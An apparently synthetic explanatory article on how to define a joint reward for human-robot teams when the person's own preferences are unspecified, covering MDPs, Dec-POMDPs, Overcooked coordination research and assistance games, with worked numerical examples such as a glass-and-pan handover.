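# Defining a joint reward for a human and a robot when the human's own reward is not well specified

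## Rewards, teams and the missing human reward

Human-robot collaboration is the branch of robotics that studies how people and robots work on a task together, such as unloading a dishwasher or carrying a table through a door. The robot needs a planner, a program that chooses its next action by working out the likely outcome of each available one. The planner needs a way to compare these outcomes, usually a reward, which is a number the designer assigns to each step of the work. The robot should act to make the total reward as large as possible.

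Designers of human-robot teams commonly assume a joint reward, a single number per step that the person and the robot both maximise. The part that measures only the task, such as the number of dishes put away, is called the task score and is easy to write down. But the person usually cares about other things too. She may want to avoid straining her back or to handle the good glasses herself, and the designer has no formula for these preferences. How to define the joint reward in that case is an open question.

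### One decision-maker

The basic model of planning is the Markov decision process (MDP). *Finite Markov Decision Processes*, a chapter of Sutton and Barto's textbook on reinforcement learning, explains it with a robot that collects empty soda cans in an office. An MDP has a set of states, which here are a high battery and a low battery, and a set of actions available in each state. The robot can search for cans, wait for someone to bring one or, when the battery is low, go home to recharge. Transition probabilities give the chance of each next state after each action. For example, a search sometimes strands the robot, but only if it starts on a low battery. The reward is 1 for each can and −3 whenever someone has to rescue the robot. "Markov" means that each state must include everything about the past that affects the future, so the planner can ignore the rest.

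Suppose a search brings in two cans on average and a low battery lasts through it half the time. Searching on a low battery then earns 0.5 × 2 − 0.5 × 3 = −0.5 at that step. Going home earns 0 and guarantees a high battery afterwards, so it is better than searching both at that step and afterwards. Many choices are less clear-cut, so the robot weighs later rewards against present ones using a discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1. It maximises the expected value of R₁ + γR₂ + γ²R₃ + …, where R₁ is the next reward, R₂ the one after it, and so on. If γ = 0.9, one can per step forever is worth 10 in total, and if γ = 0, only the next reward counts. A policy gives the probability of each action in every state, and planning means looking for the policy with the highest expected discounted sum.

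The reward at each step is a single number, even when the task is complex. Another robot in the same chapter, an arm that picks up and places objects, gets a reward of 1 for each object and a small penalty for jerky motion, so its designer has to decide how to weigh smoothness against the number of objects placed. Mistakes in the reward lead to mistakes in behaviour. For example, a chess program rewarded for capturing pieces may find a way to capture them and still lose the game.

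### What the robot cannot see

The can-collecting robot reads its battery level exactly, but most robots know their surroundings less well, and no sensor can measure what a person has in mind. A partially observable MDP (POMDP) models such cases by giving the robot observations that are only statistically related to the state. The robot keeps a belief, which assigns a probability to every possible state, and its policy maps beliefs to actions. Woodward and Wood (2012) give the formula for updating the belief in *Learning from Humans as an I-POMDP*. The robot first uses its old belief and the transition probabilities for the action it took to predict how likely each state is now. It then applies Bayes' rule, multiplying each state's probability by the chance of getting the actual observation in that state and rescaling the results so that they add up to 1.

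The hidden fact can be the person's goal. In *Robots Influencing Humans to Reveal their Goals during Collaboration and Competition*, Ghose, Gitelson and colleagues (2026) programmed a cooking robot with a list of possible dishes, all equally probable at the start. After each action by the person, the robot multiplies the probability of each dish by the chance that someone making that dish would have done the same thing at that point, then rescales the results to sum to 1. Suppose the dishes are pancakes and muffins, each at 0.5. Mixing batter is equally likely for both, so it doesn't change the probabilities. Suppose also, with invented figures, that a pancake maker would next take out a frying pan nine times in ten and a muffin maker once in ten. If the person takes one out, the probability of pancakes rises to 0.9. The calculation is easy, but figures like "nine times in ten" are hard to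 obtain because the robot must already have some model of how a person with a given goal acts.

### Two decision-makers

Littman pointed out in *Markov games as a framework for multi-agent reinforcement learning* that an MDP has only one decision-maker, so other people can only be part of its environment, with fixed behaviour. In a Markov game, every player has a set of actions and a reward function, and the next state depends on all the players' actions. Littman studied two players with opposed aims, where one reward function is enough because one player maximises what the other minimises. One function is also enough in a common-payoff game, where all players receive the same reward. Other two-player games need two, as in the hidden-utility Markov game of *Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased* (2023), where the robot maximises the task score and the person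 maximises a different reward that only she knows.

When there is a second player, how good a policy is depends on the other player. Littman trained a simulated soccer player against an opponent that moved at random. The trained player then won 99.4% of its games against that opponent but 26.1% against a simple hand-written one. A player can look for a best response, which *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) defines as the policy that maximises reward given a fixed policy for the other player. How good a policy is still depends on the other player when the two cooperate. For example, a robot that goes to the left end of a table helps only if the person goes to the right end.

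The robot controls only its own actions, so it has to predict the person's. *Mathematical Models of Adaptation in Human-Robot Collaboration* (Nikolaidis, Forlizzi and colleagues, 2017) explains that the robot has to maximise its expected reward over the policies the person might follow, whereas a robot that controlled both sets of actions would compute the best pair of policies.

In principle a designer could get those policies by recording what people do in every state, but few would want to, even for a small task. *Robust Robot Planning for Human-Robot Collaboration* (You, Thomas and colleagues, 2023) describes a simulated repair job in which a person and a robot move about a grid of twelve cells with two broken devices and a third that needs maintenance. The task has 2,304 states, and the person has seven actions. A table of her behaviour would need thousands of entries, and it would go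 out of date whenever the robot changed its policy, since what she does depends on what the robot does. The paper instead uses two candidate reward functions, which are identical except that one includes a bonus of 10 for repairing the left device first and the other includes the same bonus for repairing the right one first. From each function, the planner computes how a person with that reward would act, including in situations where nobody has ever observed her. The main advantage of giving the person a reward is that a few numbers can replace a very long table of behaviour.

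The method is circular because sensible behaviour for the person depends on the robot's policy, which the planner has not yet computed. You et al. call this a chicken-and-egg problem and get round it by assuming, in a first pass, that the person can control the robot too.

Assuming that a person has some hidden reward also does little by itself to predict how they will act. *Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased* proves that for any fixed way of acting, some hidden reward makes it an equilibrium, an outcome in which neither player gains by changing policy alone. The assumption therefore rules out no fixed way of acting. Predictions come from the designer's shortlist of candidate rewards, together with a human model, which is the robot's assumption about how a person's reward and beliefs lead to actions.

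### Why one reward for both, and why hers is hard to get

It is natural to assume that two partners with the same job share the net reward, meaning everything gained minus everything spent. The human and the robot both want the table out of the room, and there is no obvious reason to build a household robot whose interests compete with its owner's. The assumption is also convenient. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues note that a cooperative game has a well-defined best pair of policies, whereas with two different rewards, the pair that is best by the human's reward may not be best by the robot's.

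In *Planning with Verbal Communication for Human-Robot Collaboration*, Nikolaidis, Kwon and colleagues (2017) plan a table-carrying task on this basis, with one reward per step for the team. The better plan has the robot face the door, because its sensors can then find the exit. In their pilot studies, several participants still wanted to impose their own preference on the robot. When it did not adapt, people lost trust in it and were hesitant to work with it again.

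That result counts against the strong version of a shared reward, in which the total that both partners should try to raise is the task score. The participants did not behave as if it were. The result does not count against the weak version, in which the total also includes things like the human's preferences and trust. Nearly any cooperative task fits the weak version. What the participants cared about beyond the score belongs in an own term, a part of the reward that reflects what one partner cares about apart from the task. A designer who accepts only the weak version still has to specify that term, which is difficult for several reasons.

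People misstate their objectives, which Hadfield-Menell and colleagues illustrate with King Midas, who asked that everything he touched turn to gold. Even an accurate request leaves out a great deal. In an example from Ghose and colleagues, a person asks for oatmeal without specifying milk or water, the toppings or the order of the steps. Watching her cannot fully determine her reward either, because many reward functions fit the same behaviour, as Hadfield-Menell and colleagues observe. Her choices are also imperfect evidence of what she wants because her time and attention are limited. Her reward may also change while she works, since people sometimes adopt a robot's approach after watching it and seeing the results. *Mathematical Models of Adaptation in Human-Robot Collaboration* allows for this, while Ghose and colleagues assume that the goal stays fixed. If the aim is simply to please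 her, Woodward and Wood list how to measure that as an open question.

Some preferences are about who does which part of a task, so no description of the finished job would capture them. In *Learning Human Contribution Preferences in Collaborative Human-Robot Tasks*, Zhao, Simmons and Admoni describe a person unloading a dishwasher who is happy to let the robot handle the silverware but does not trust it with the glasses. The dishwasher ends up empty either way, but she cares who handles the glasses.

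### A glass and a pan

The dishwasher example can be worked through by hand if it is reduced to two items and one move. A glass and a pan are left, and the person and the robot each reach for one of them. The task score is 6 if the robot takes the glass and the person takes the pan, 4 if the person takes the glass and the robot takes the pan, and 0 if both reach for the same item. With probability p, handling the glass herself is worth a further 5 to the person, and otherwise it is worth nothing extra. She knows whether it is worth the extra 5, but the robot knows only p. She doesn't get the extra 5 if both reach for the glass, so the total is 0 whenever they reach for the same item.

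| Who takes what | Task score | Task score plus her own term, if the glass matters to her | Task score plus her own term, if it does not |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robot the glass, person the pan | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| Person the glass, robot the pan | 4 | 9 | 4 |
| Both the same item | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The robot should have the glass if only the task score counts. Once her own term counts too, the better division depends on whether the glass matters to her, which only she knows. Giving the robot the glass scores 6 either way, while giving it to her scores 9 if it matters to her and 4 if it does not.

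Even on the task score alone, taking the glass earns the robot 6 only if the human takes the pan. Both divisions of labour are equilibria, because whoever switches alone causes a collision. Nikolaidis, Forlizzi and colleagues count this among the basic obstacles to planning for a team, because most real problems have several equilibria even when the two rewards are identical, and without some signal neither partner can tell which one the other is heading for. Suppose the robot has to choose before it sees her hand move, and let q be the probability that she reaches for the glass. Taking the glass earns the robot an expected task score of 6 × (1 − q), and taking the pan earns 4 × q. The two are equal at q = 0.6, so the best response is the glass when q is lower and the pan when it is higher.

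The robot needs q, the probability that she will reach for the glass, but the example gives only p, the probability that she cares about it. Deriving q from p requires a model of the human. If she reaches for the glass exactly when she cares about it, q equals p. If she follows the task score and trusts the robot to do the same, she leaves the glass alone, and q is 0 whatever p is. A robot that assumes she follows the task score, when she actually acts on what she cares about, will reach for the glass every time and collide with her whenever she cares about it.

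A designer has four main options for what the robot should maximise. The robot can take the task score alone as the joint reward. It can take the person's own reward, which at first only she knows, and learn about it as they work; this is the assistance game. It can maximise the sum of the task score and separate terms for each partner. Or the designer can leave the person's reward out altogether. *Framing Human-Robot Task Communication as a POMDP* (Woodward and Wood, 2012) does this, penalising a robot only for its uncertainty about the task a person is trying to teach it.

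## Using the task score as the joint reward

The simplest option is to ignore what the person wants and have the robot maximise the task score, and there is a good case for doing so. Anyone can count the dishes put away, so a designer can compare two robots on the same number. The designer also doesn't have to decide how many dishes a sore back is worth, as they would if the reward included the person's wishes. The robot can't misread the person's preferences, because it doesn't try to infer them. Both partners receive the same reward, so the planner can look for the highest-scoring pair of policies without deciding whose interests come first. A person who mainly wants the job done loses very little under this approach.

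### The best joint plan

The standard model for such a team is the decentralised partially observable Markov decision process (Dec-POMDP), which extends the POMDP to several decision-makers. *Policy Iteration for Decentralized Control of Markov Decision Processes* (2014) defines it as a tuple ⟨I, S, A, T, R, Ω, O⟩. I is the set of agents, S is the set of states, and A is the set of joint actions, each consisting of one action per agent. T gives the probability of each next state after a joint action, and R is the single reward that all the agents share. Ω contains the observations each agent can receive, and O gives their probabilities. Each agent must act only on its own observations.

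Adding the second agent makes planning much harder. A lone robot can summarize everything it has seen in one belief about the state. Two agents who have seen different things generally share no such summary, so each may need a plan that covers every sequence of observations it could receive. If an agent has six actions and gets one of two possible observations after each step, a three-step plan needs one action for the first step, two for the second and four for the third. Those seven choices allow 6⁷ = 279,936 different plans. A ten-step plan needs 1,023 choices, and the number of possible plans has almost 800 digits.

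*The Complexity of Decentralized Control of Markov Decision Processes* (2013) proves that this control problem is NEXP-complete with two or more agents and a fixed number of steps. This puts it among the hardest problems whose solutions a computer can check in exponential time. No algorithm can solve every instance in polynomial time, and in practice the time needed may be doubly exponential.

The problem is easier in some special cases. According to *Decentralized Control of Cooperative Systems* (2011), it drops to NP-complete if neither agent's actions affect what happens to the other or what the other observes, and their combined observations reveal the full state. If the agents also have a single shared goal and uniform costs, it can be solved in polynomial time. But two partners in a kitchen get in each other's way all the time, so these cases exclude most work that people and robots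 would do together. Planning only one step doesn't help much either. Team decision theory studies agents who share a payoff but have different information, and the same paper cites a proof by Papadimitriou and Tsitsiklis that a simple two-agent decision problem is already NP-hard when one agent has two actions and the other has three.

Even a perfect solution would depend on the strong assumption that the person reasons as the planner does. The designer can install only the robot's half of the best pair of policies, and the person has to work out her own half. For it to match the robot's, she must have the same objective and the same understanding of the task as the planner, and she must pick the same joint plan when several are equally good.

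### Overcooked and self-play

Carroll, Shah and colleagues (2019), in *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination*, built what became the standard test of this assumption, a simplified version of the video game Overcooked. Two cooks share a small kitchen. They put three onions in a pot, wait 20 time steps for the soup to cook, put it on a dish and serve it, and the team gets 20 points. Each cook can move in four directions, stand still or interact with whatever is in front of them. One of the five kitchens is so cramped that the cooks easily collide, and in another neither can serve a soup without the other's help. Both cooks see the whole kitchen, so private observations are no longer a problem and a planner can compute a nearly optimal joint plan, but the partner is still a problem.

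The usual way to train a game-playing program is self-play, in which it practises against copies of itself. Self-play has produced programs that beat experts at Go and other competitive games without training against humans. Carroll and colleagues use two small games to explain why this success need not carry over to teamwork. In the competitive game, the program plans for the worst and expects a reward of 3, but its human opponent makes a mistake and it gets 7. In the common-payoff game, the program expects its human partner to help it reach the best outcome, worth 8, but the human makes a mistake and both get 1, the worst result in the game. Human mistakes help the program in competition but hurt it in teamwork, especially if it has not planned for them.

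They measured the effect in Overcooked by recording pairs of people playing and training two models to imitate them, each on a separate half of the data. One model served as a training partner and the other as a stand-in for a human in the tests. Programs trained by self-play scored very well when paired with themselves, but with the stand-in they struggled to match a program that only imitated people. A program trained alongside the first human model did much better with the stand-in. The near-optimal joint planner did far worse with the stand-in than with itself. Giving a planner the exact human model helped, but a planner with an inaccurate model could do much worse because the two players got stuck. In games with real people, the program trained alongside the human model beat the self-play programs in most kitchens, though the differences were smaller.

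One of their examples closely resembles the collision over the glass. A person stands near the clean dishes and a finished soup, and the program stands by a pot that needs another onion. Because of the kitchen's layout, the best plan is for her to fetch the onion and for the program to serve the soup. But she is evidently about to pick up a dish and serve the soup herself. A program that assumes she will play optimally predicts that she will turn round for the onion, so it heads for a dish as well.

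*Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased* compared models trained on these recordings with the people in them, by each player's share of the deliveries and of the onions put in pots. The models covered only part of the range of human play, so a high score with these stand-ins is weaker evidence than a high score with people.

### Practising with many partners

Recording people is expensive, so researchers soon tried to get the same benefit without it. In *Collaborating with Humans without Human Data*, Strouse, McKee and colleagues (2021) introduced a method called Fictitious Co-Play. They trained 32 self-play programs that differed only in their random starting points, and saved a version of each from the beginning, middle and end of training. They then trained a new program as the best response to the whole pool. Programs trained separately end up behaving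 differently, for example in which way they step when two cooks meet, and the early versions stand in for unskilled partners.

With a stand-in for a human, the new program averaged 10.6 deliveries per game when its pool included the early versions and 4.7 when it did not. With an untrained partner, the averages were 8.6 and 1.0. In games with 114 people, the program scored higher on average than programs trained by self-play or with an imitation of a human, and the participants preferred it.

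This method no longer assumes that the person is a copy of the planner, but it still assumes that she shares the planner's objective. Every partner in the pool is trained to raise the score, and the beginners are just bad at it. (Hidden-utility self-play, discussed later, gives the practice partners other rewards.) Strouse and colleagues acknowledge that their method needs a known, fixed reward and may produce poor partners if this reward does not fit how people approach the task.

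Most earlier programs trained and played in the same kitchen, but recent work has trained them in a wider range of situations. *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination* (Zhang, Liang and colleagues, 2026) reports that Jha and colleagues found in 2025 that a single self-play program could coordinate with people if it had practised in many computer-generated kitchens. Zhang and colleagues trained a program with a pool of partners across many kitchens. It also had to predict the next state of the game, which requires some idea of what the partner will do. In a study with 73 people, it scored higher than five earlier methods, including Fictitious Co-Play, in two kitchens that were absent from its own training.

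The program also adjusts to its partner's skill. In one situation, the nearest pot holds one onion and another pot holds two. With a well-trained partner, the program drops its onion in the nearest pot, since the partner will probably add the last one. With a weaker partner, the program walks to the other pot and completes that soup itself.

In *Adaptive Human–AI Coordination via Hierarchical Action Disentanglement*, Ahmad, Nakisa and Rastgoo (2026) give their program a small set of distinct ways of playing and let it choose among them as it watches its partner. In tests with 24 people, it averaged 118 points in the cramped kitchen, compared with 80 for an earlier program of the same type. In the kitchen where neither cook can serve alone, the averages were 35 and 20. So programs trained on the score alone are still getting better at working with people, at least in a game where the score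 is the stated goal.

The original Overcooked has only one dish to cook. Some newer tests offer a choice, which makes agreement harder. *Improving Human-AI Coordination through Online Adversarial Training and Generative Models* (2025) includes a kitchen with two possible dishes in its study of 40 people. *NestRL* (Biswas, Kalwar and colleagues, 2026) uses three recipes, and both cooks must contribute to the same one. Programs trained in pairs succeeded in every game with their training partners but in only 18.75% of games with new partners. Even programs that had settled on the same recipe often failed together, which suggests that each pair had developed private signals.

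*NestRL* also accounts for people adapting to the robot while it adapts to them. A set of programs first learns to adapt to partners that follow fixed policies. These programs are then frozen, and the final program trains with them. Because no two programs learn at the same time, they cannot develop private signals together. The final program succeeded in 82% of games with new adaptive partners. In tests with 25 people, it delivered a dish in 79.6% of games, compared with 52.0% for the best competing method.

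The program mostly succeeded by leading. With simulated partners that could cook every recipe, it committed to a recipe before the partner did in about 80% of games, and when it led, the partner followed 84% of the time. The partner loses nothing by following because all three recipes count equally as successes, but a person with a favourite recipe could lose out if the program chose another. Biswas and colleagues leave the study of partners with hidden goals or preferences to future work.

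### When the person misjudges the robot

A person may depart from the best joint plan because she is wrong about what the robot can do. *Game-Theoretic Modeling of Human Adaptation in Human-Robot Collaboration* (Nikolaidis, Nath and colleagues, 2017) describes a game in which both players receive the same payoff but only the robot knows the true payoff table. The human has her own table, which may be wrong. In each round the robot acts first, and the human chooses the action that looks best in her table's row for the robot's action. With probability α she then learns the true payoffs in that row, and otherwise she learns nothing.

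In their experiment, a person and a robot arm clear two cups and two bottles off a table, and the reward is the number of objects that end up in bins. The person does not know that the arm may knock a bin off the table while reaching for the nearer bottle, or that it is too weak to lift the farther bottle unless she empties that bottle first.

| Robot's action | She clears the cups | She also moves the bin | She also moves the bin and empties the bottle |
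|---|---|---|---|
| Does nothing | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Picks up the nearer bottle | 1 | 3 | 3 |
| Picks up both bottles | 0 | 0 | 4 |

At first she clears the cups, whatever the robot does, so in a single round the robot should do nothing, which earns 2. But if the robot tries for both bottles, she can see what goes wrong, and once she knows, the team can earn 4 per round. The researchers set α at 0.9 and the number of rounds at three. If the robot tries for both bottles every time, the expected payoff is 0 in the first round, 0.9 × 4 = 3.6 in the second and 0.99 × 4 = 3.96 in the third, or 7.56 in total. Going for the nearer bottle every time earns 1 + 2.8 + 2.98 = 6.78, and doing nothing earns 6, so the best plan is to fail on purpose in the first round. With only two rounds, doing nothing would be better, because it would earn 4 and trying for both bottles would earn 3.6.

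The researchers compared this robot with one that assumed a person learns the whole table from any one row. The second robot starts with the nearer bottle, which earns 1 instead of 0, and then tries for both, expecting the person to have emptied the farther bottle by then. But the person has only seen the bin fall, so she has no reason to empty anything. In one version of the experiment, six of the ten participants who worked with the second robot left the bottle full in the second round. Across 60 participants, the first robot earned 42% more than the second when it had to infer what the person had learned, and 52% more when the experimenter told it.

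Planning is also easier when the robot can directly observe which rows she has learned. The computation then grows only in proportion to m, the number of robot actions, times the number of rounds. If the robot has to infer what she has learned, each row can be untried, possibly learned or known, which gives 3ᵐ states to plan over. Once she has learned a row, the robot never does better by moving on to one she has not learned, so the planner can ignore most of the possible sequences.

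Nikolaidis and colleagues keep the task score as the joint reward and treat the human's departures from the best plan as mistakes. This suits their task, where the experimenter told participants to maximise the number of objects in the bins, but it may not suit the dishwasher. A person who keeps the glasses to herself because she thinks the robot will break them may change her mind after watching it handle a few. If she simply likes to do the glasses, she isn't making a mistake that the robot could correct.

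### Different rewards in the service of one score

*Optimal Rewards for Cooperative Agents* (Liu, Singh and colleagues, 2014) shows that when a team's success is measured by one score, having each member maximise that score can be a mistake if the members are limited. It separates the objective reward, which measures how well the team has done, from the guidance reward, which an individual agent tries to maximise when it plans. An earlier version of the work, *Optimal Rewards in Multiagent Teams* (Liu, Singh and colleagues), gives the formula. If the team's history h has |h| steps and Rᴼ is the objective reward, the team's result is U(h) = (1/|h|) Σ Rᴼ(hₜ). The designer looks for the guidance rewards R¹, R² and so on that maximise the expected value of U(h), given how these particular agents plan. Giving everyone Rᴼ is one of the options, so the best choice can't be worse than that.

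It can be better because an agent with limited foresight misses rewards that are many steps away. In one of their simulations, two agents live on a small grid. Food appears at the far end of one of five corridors, and a shelter at the other end breaks with probability 0.3 at each step. The team earns reward for gathering food and loses reward while the shelter is broken. Each agent looks only a few steps ahead, can't communicate, and predicts what the other will do from its past actions. An agent standing at the shelter may not look far enough ahead to see any benefit in walking up a corridor.

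The researchers added one term to each agent's reward, a coefficient multiplied by a measure of how long ago the agent last visited its current location. Each agent adjusted its own coefficient over time. Typically, one agent's coefficient became slightly positive, which made it wander and find food, while the other's became slightly negative, which kept it near the shelter, ready for repairs. A single reward for both agents could not have encouraged one to explore and the other to stay put.

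Teams with separately learned rewards scored higher than teams that used the plain score at every limit on computing time that the researchers tried, even though learning the rewards used some of that time. When the researchers added an action for standing still, food gatherers guided by the plain score stood still 1,113 times per run in one setting, compared with 185 times for those with learned rewards. But in a second simulation, where two agents with no separate roles chase a prey into a corner, one learned reward for both worked better than two. And in the food task, agents that could plan far enough ahead divided the work just as well using the plain score.

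A designer who judges a human-robot team by the task score can therefore still give the robot's planner a different reward. A robot that can't plan far ahead may serve the team better if its reward includes a small bonus for staying at its station. The designer can only do this for the robot, though. The simulated agents have no interests apart from the score, and their extra reward terms are there to raise it, but a person has her own reward, which nobody chose for that purpose.

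### The glass again

In the example of the glass and the pan, the joint plan with the highest task score has the robot reach for the glass, which scores 6, but a collision there scores 0. If the human wants the glass in half the rounds and reaches for it exactly when she wants it, the average score is 3 per round instead of the planned 6.

Training the robot with many partners would help if it can see her hand move before it commits to an action. Both divisions of the work are equilibria, so a pool of separately trained partners is likely to include some that take the glass. The robot's best response to these partners is to take the pan, which scores 4 instead of 0. It can then respond the same way to her without knowing why she wants the glass.

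Over several rounds, however, the task score can favour a robot that insists. Suppose she wants the glass every time but gives it up for good after one collision. Over four rounds, a robot that always reaches for the glass scores 0 + 6 + 6 + 6 = 18, while one that leaves it to her scores 4 × 4 = 16, so a robot that maximises the task score will insist. If her own term is included in the reward, the total for insisting is still 18, but the total for leaving her the glass is 9 × 4 = 36. Better predictions of how she adapts would not fix this, because they would only make the robot more confident that insisting will work.

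## Using the person's own reward, hidden from the robot

A robot that maximises the task score will insist on the glass if it expects the person to give in. An assistance game removes that reason to insist by making the joint reward the person's own reward, which only she knows at first. The robot gets a low reward whenever she does, so it has a reason to find out whether the glass matters to her.

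The reward at each step is R(s, a_H, a_R; θ), where s is the state, a_H is the person's action and a_R is the robot's. The parameter θ, which is hidden from the robot, identifies which of the possible reward functions is hers. In the example of the glass and the pan, θ has two values, because the glass either matters to her or does not. R is the task score plus her own term. The designer no longer has to know what the person wants, but still has to write down R, list the possible values of θ and give each one a probability.

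### From hidden goals to a shared game

*A Computational Decision Theory for Interactive Assistants* (Fern and Tadepalli) introduced an early version of this model, the hidden-goal MDP, and *A Decision-Theoretic Model of Assistance* (Fern, Natarajan and colleagues, 2014) developed it. The person picks a goal, such as a dish to cook or a computer folder to open, from a finite list and keeps it until the end. She and the assistant take turns acting. The assistant sees the state and her actions but not her goal, and it tries to maximise her total reward. The designer also supplies her policy for each goal, and these policies don't have to be good.

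The person is then part of the environment, and the assistant's problem is an ordinary POMDP in which only her goal is hidden. *Shared Autonomy via Hindsight Optimization for Teleoperation and Teaming* (2017) uses the same model for robots that a person steers and for human-robot teams. In that paper, the robot observes the person's current action before choosing its own.

Planning can be hard even when the robot knows everything except the person's goal. Fern and colleagues prove that the problem is PSPACE-complete even when every action has a deterministic outcome. This puts it among the hardest problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, whereas an ordinary POMDP with deterministic outcomes is only NP-complete. The problem is harder because the person's choices can be random even if nothing else is. In the hard cases that the proof constructs, her actions reveal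 almost nothing about her goal until it is too late for the robot to help.

Most real tasks are easier than that, so they also study a restricted version in which the assistant offers to help with one possible next action at a time. The user accepts the help if she wanted to take that action anyway, and otherwise ignores it and loses nothing. An assistant that follows a simple rule, looking only one step ahead, then does nearly as well as one that knows the goal. With a variant of this rule, the shortfall grows with the logarithm of the number of goals, so doubling the number of dishes adds only a fixed amount to it. In tests with people in two simple computer games, and in a tool for finding folders, their assistants substantially reduced the user's work.

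However, a person treated as part of the environment has no reason to teach the robot. In *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues (2018) use a cooking task to show what this leaves out. The person wants either a sandwich (two units of bread and one of meat) or a tomato soup (one of bread, one of meat and two of tomatoes). At each step, she and the robot can each prepare one unit of an ingredient or do nothing, and both earn a reward of 1 if they end up with the dish she wants.

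If she thinks only about her recipe and what is already on the counter, she may start with the meat. Both dishes need meat, so the robot learns nothing about which one she wants. If she wants soup and also considers what the robot will conclude, starting with a tomato is better. Once the robot expects this, bread becomes informative too, because someone who wanted soup would have started with a tomato. Her best action depends on how the robot will interpret it, so the designer can't write down her policy before planning the robot's.

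Hadfield-Menell and colleagues therefore made the person a player in the game. They called this game cooperative inverse reinforcement learning (CIRL), though later papers mostly call it an assistance game. They define it as a tuple ⟨S, {A_H, A_R}, T, {Θ, R}, P₀, γ⟩. The states S, transition probabilities T and discount factor γ are those of an MDP, and A_H and A_R are the sets of actions available to the person and the robot. Θ is the set of possible values of θ, R is the reward function above, and P₀ is the joint distribution from which the starting state and θ are drawn. Only the person sees θ, which never changes. At every step, both players see the state, act, receive the same reward, and see each other's action.

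Ordinary inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) infers a person's reward function from her behaviour, and usually assumes that she acts as if nobody were watching. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also point out that a robot may infer from watching someone in the morning that she wants coffee, but its designer does not want the robot to seek coffee for itself. In an assistance game, the robot's objective is always to maximise her reward, and learning about θ only helps it work out how. The designer does not have to add a bonus for teaching or learning, because both raise the players' shared reward.

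### Why the robot's belief is enough

Solving a general Dec-POMDP is NEXP-complete, but an assistance game is a kind of Dec-POMDP that is much easier to solve. We can see why by imagining a coordinator who sees the state and all past actions but not θ. Before each step, the coordinator gives the robot an action and the person a rule that covers every value of θ, such as "prepare a tomato if you want soup and bread if you want a sandwich." She applies the rule to her own θ, and the coordinator uses her action to update its belief about θ.

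The coordinator is a single decision-maker solving a POMDP whose hidden state is just the pair (s, θ). Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that the coordinator can earn as much as any pair of policies in the original game. In a general Dec-POMDP, the hidden state would also have to include everything each player had privately observed, so it would grow with every step. Here the only private information is θ, which the person learns once, at the start.

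The robot has seen everything the coordinator has, so it can hold the same belief. Some best pair of policies therefore depends only on the current state and the robot's belief about θ. If the robot gives soup a probability of 0.7, it doesn't need to remember which actions led to that figure. The person can work out the figure too, because she has seen the same evidence.

The coordinator still has many rules to choose from. With four options per step and two dishes, there are 4² = 16 rules for the person, and combining them with the robot's four actions gives 64 choices. With ten dishes there are more than four million. Malik and colleagues found a way to avoid searching through the rules. The planner works backwards from the end of the task, so by the time it reaches a step, it has already computed how the robot would respond to each of her actions. It can then calculate her best action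 for each θ directly and compare only the robot's four actions. The answer is still optimal, and exact planners ran several orders of magnitude faster. The method also works if she is noisily rational, meaning that she is more likely to choose an action the better it is.

The best pair of policies is the best plan the two could agree on before she learned θ. As with the task score, the designer can program only the robot's half. One reviewer of the 2016 paper by Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found it strange that both players know the probabilities in P₀, and suggested treating them as the robot's own starting belief. That is a more natural reading, but a person who doesn't know the robot's starting belief cannot calculate its current one, so she cannot tell exactly what her actions will teach it.

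### Paperclips and staples

A small example from Hadfield-Menell and colleagues shows why a person might choose an action that looks slightly worse. A paperclip is worth θ to her, where θ is between 0 and 1, and a staple is worth 1 − θ. She acts once, making two items in any combination. The robot then acts once, making either 50 of each item or 90 of either one. It initially treats all values of θ as equally likely.

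Suppose θ is 0.49, so she very slightly prefers staples. If she acts as if she were alone, she makes two staples, worth 2 × 0.51 = 1.02. The robot assumes she acts this way, so it learns only that θ is below 0.5. The remaining values average 0.25, and because the reward is linear in θ, the robot can plan as if θ were 0.25. It then estimates that 90 staples are worth 67.5 and 50 of each are worth 50, so it makes 90 staples. They are really worth 90 × 0.51 = 45.9 to her, which brings the total to 46.92.

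If she makes one of each instead, she earns 1. A person acting as if alone would do this only if θ were exactly 0.5, so the robot concludes that she values both items equally and makes 50 of each, bringing the total to 51. The reward is 0.02 lower on her turn but 4.1 higher on the robot's.

Two staples followed by 90 more are worth 92 × (1 − θ), which exceeds 51 only if θ is below 41/92, or about 0.446. In the best equilibrium she therefore makes one of each when θ is between 41/92 and 51/92. Only about 11% of the possible values fall in this range, and the gain is small for many of them. The example proves that acting as if alone is not always best, but a designer who ignored teaching here would reduce the total, averaged over all values of θ, only from about 69.3 to 69.

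The robot in this example still interprets her action literally, and she gets a better result because she knows that it will. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026) shows that in other tasks, literal inference limits how much a robot can learn.

Teaching made a larger difference in a simulated navigation task. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues had a simulated person steer a robot around a grid for the first half of the time. The robot then started from a random place and moved on its own. A person who acted as if alone went straight to the best spot and stayed there, so the robot learned little except where that spot was. A teaching person visited both of the good areas. Across 500 randomly chosen rewards, robots with a teaching person formed estimates significantly closer to the true reward and collected more of it. However, the teaching person was a program that knew how the robot learned,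 and one of the paper's reviewers asked for evidence from real data.

### What watching her is worth

In the example of the glass and the pan, suppose that the glass matters to her with probability p = 0.5.

| What the team does | Reward if the glass matters to her | Reward if it does not | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| She takes what she wants, ignoring the robot, which takes the pan | 9 | 0 | 4.5 |
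| They agree in advance that she takes the glass and the robot the pan | 9 | 4 | 6.5 |
| She reaches first, and the robot takes the other item | 9 | 6 | 7.5 |

If she reaches for the glass exactly when it matters to her, and the robot has to choose at the same moment, its best response is the pan. That averages 4.5, because they collide whenever she goes for the pan too, but taking the glass would average only 3. An agreement to leave her the glass every time avoids collisions and averages 6.5, although half the time she handles a glass she does not care about. If the robot can watch her hand first, the average is 7.5, the same as if it had known θ. It doesn't need a belief about θ because it can take whatever she leaves.

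Here, watching earns 1 point more than the best agreement. The gain would be largest at p = 0.4, where the two possible agreements both earn 6 and watching earns 7.2. If p is 0 or 1, the robot has nothing to learn, so watching earns no more than the best agreement.

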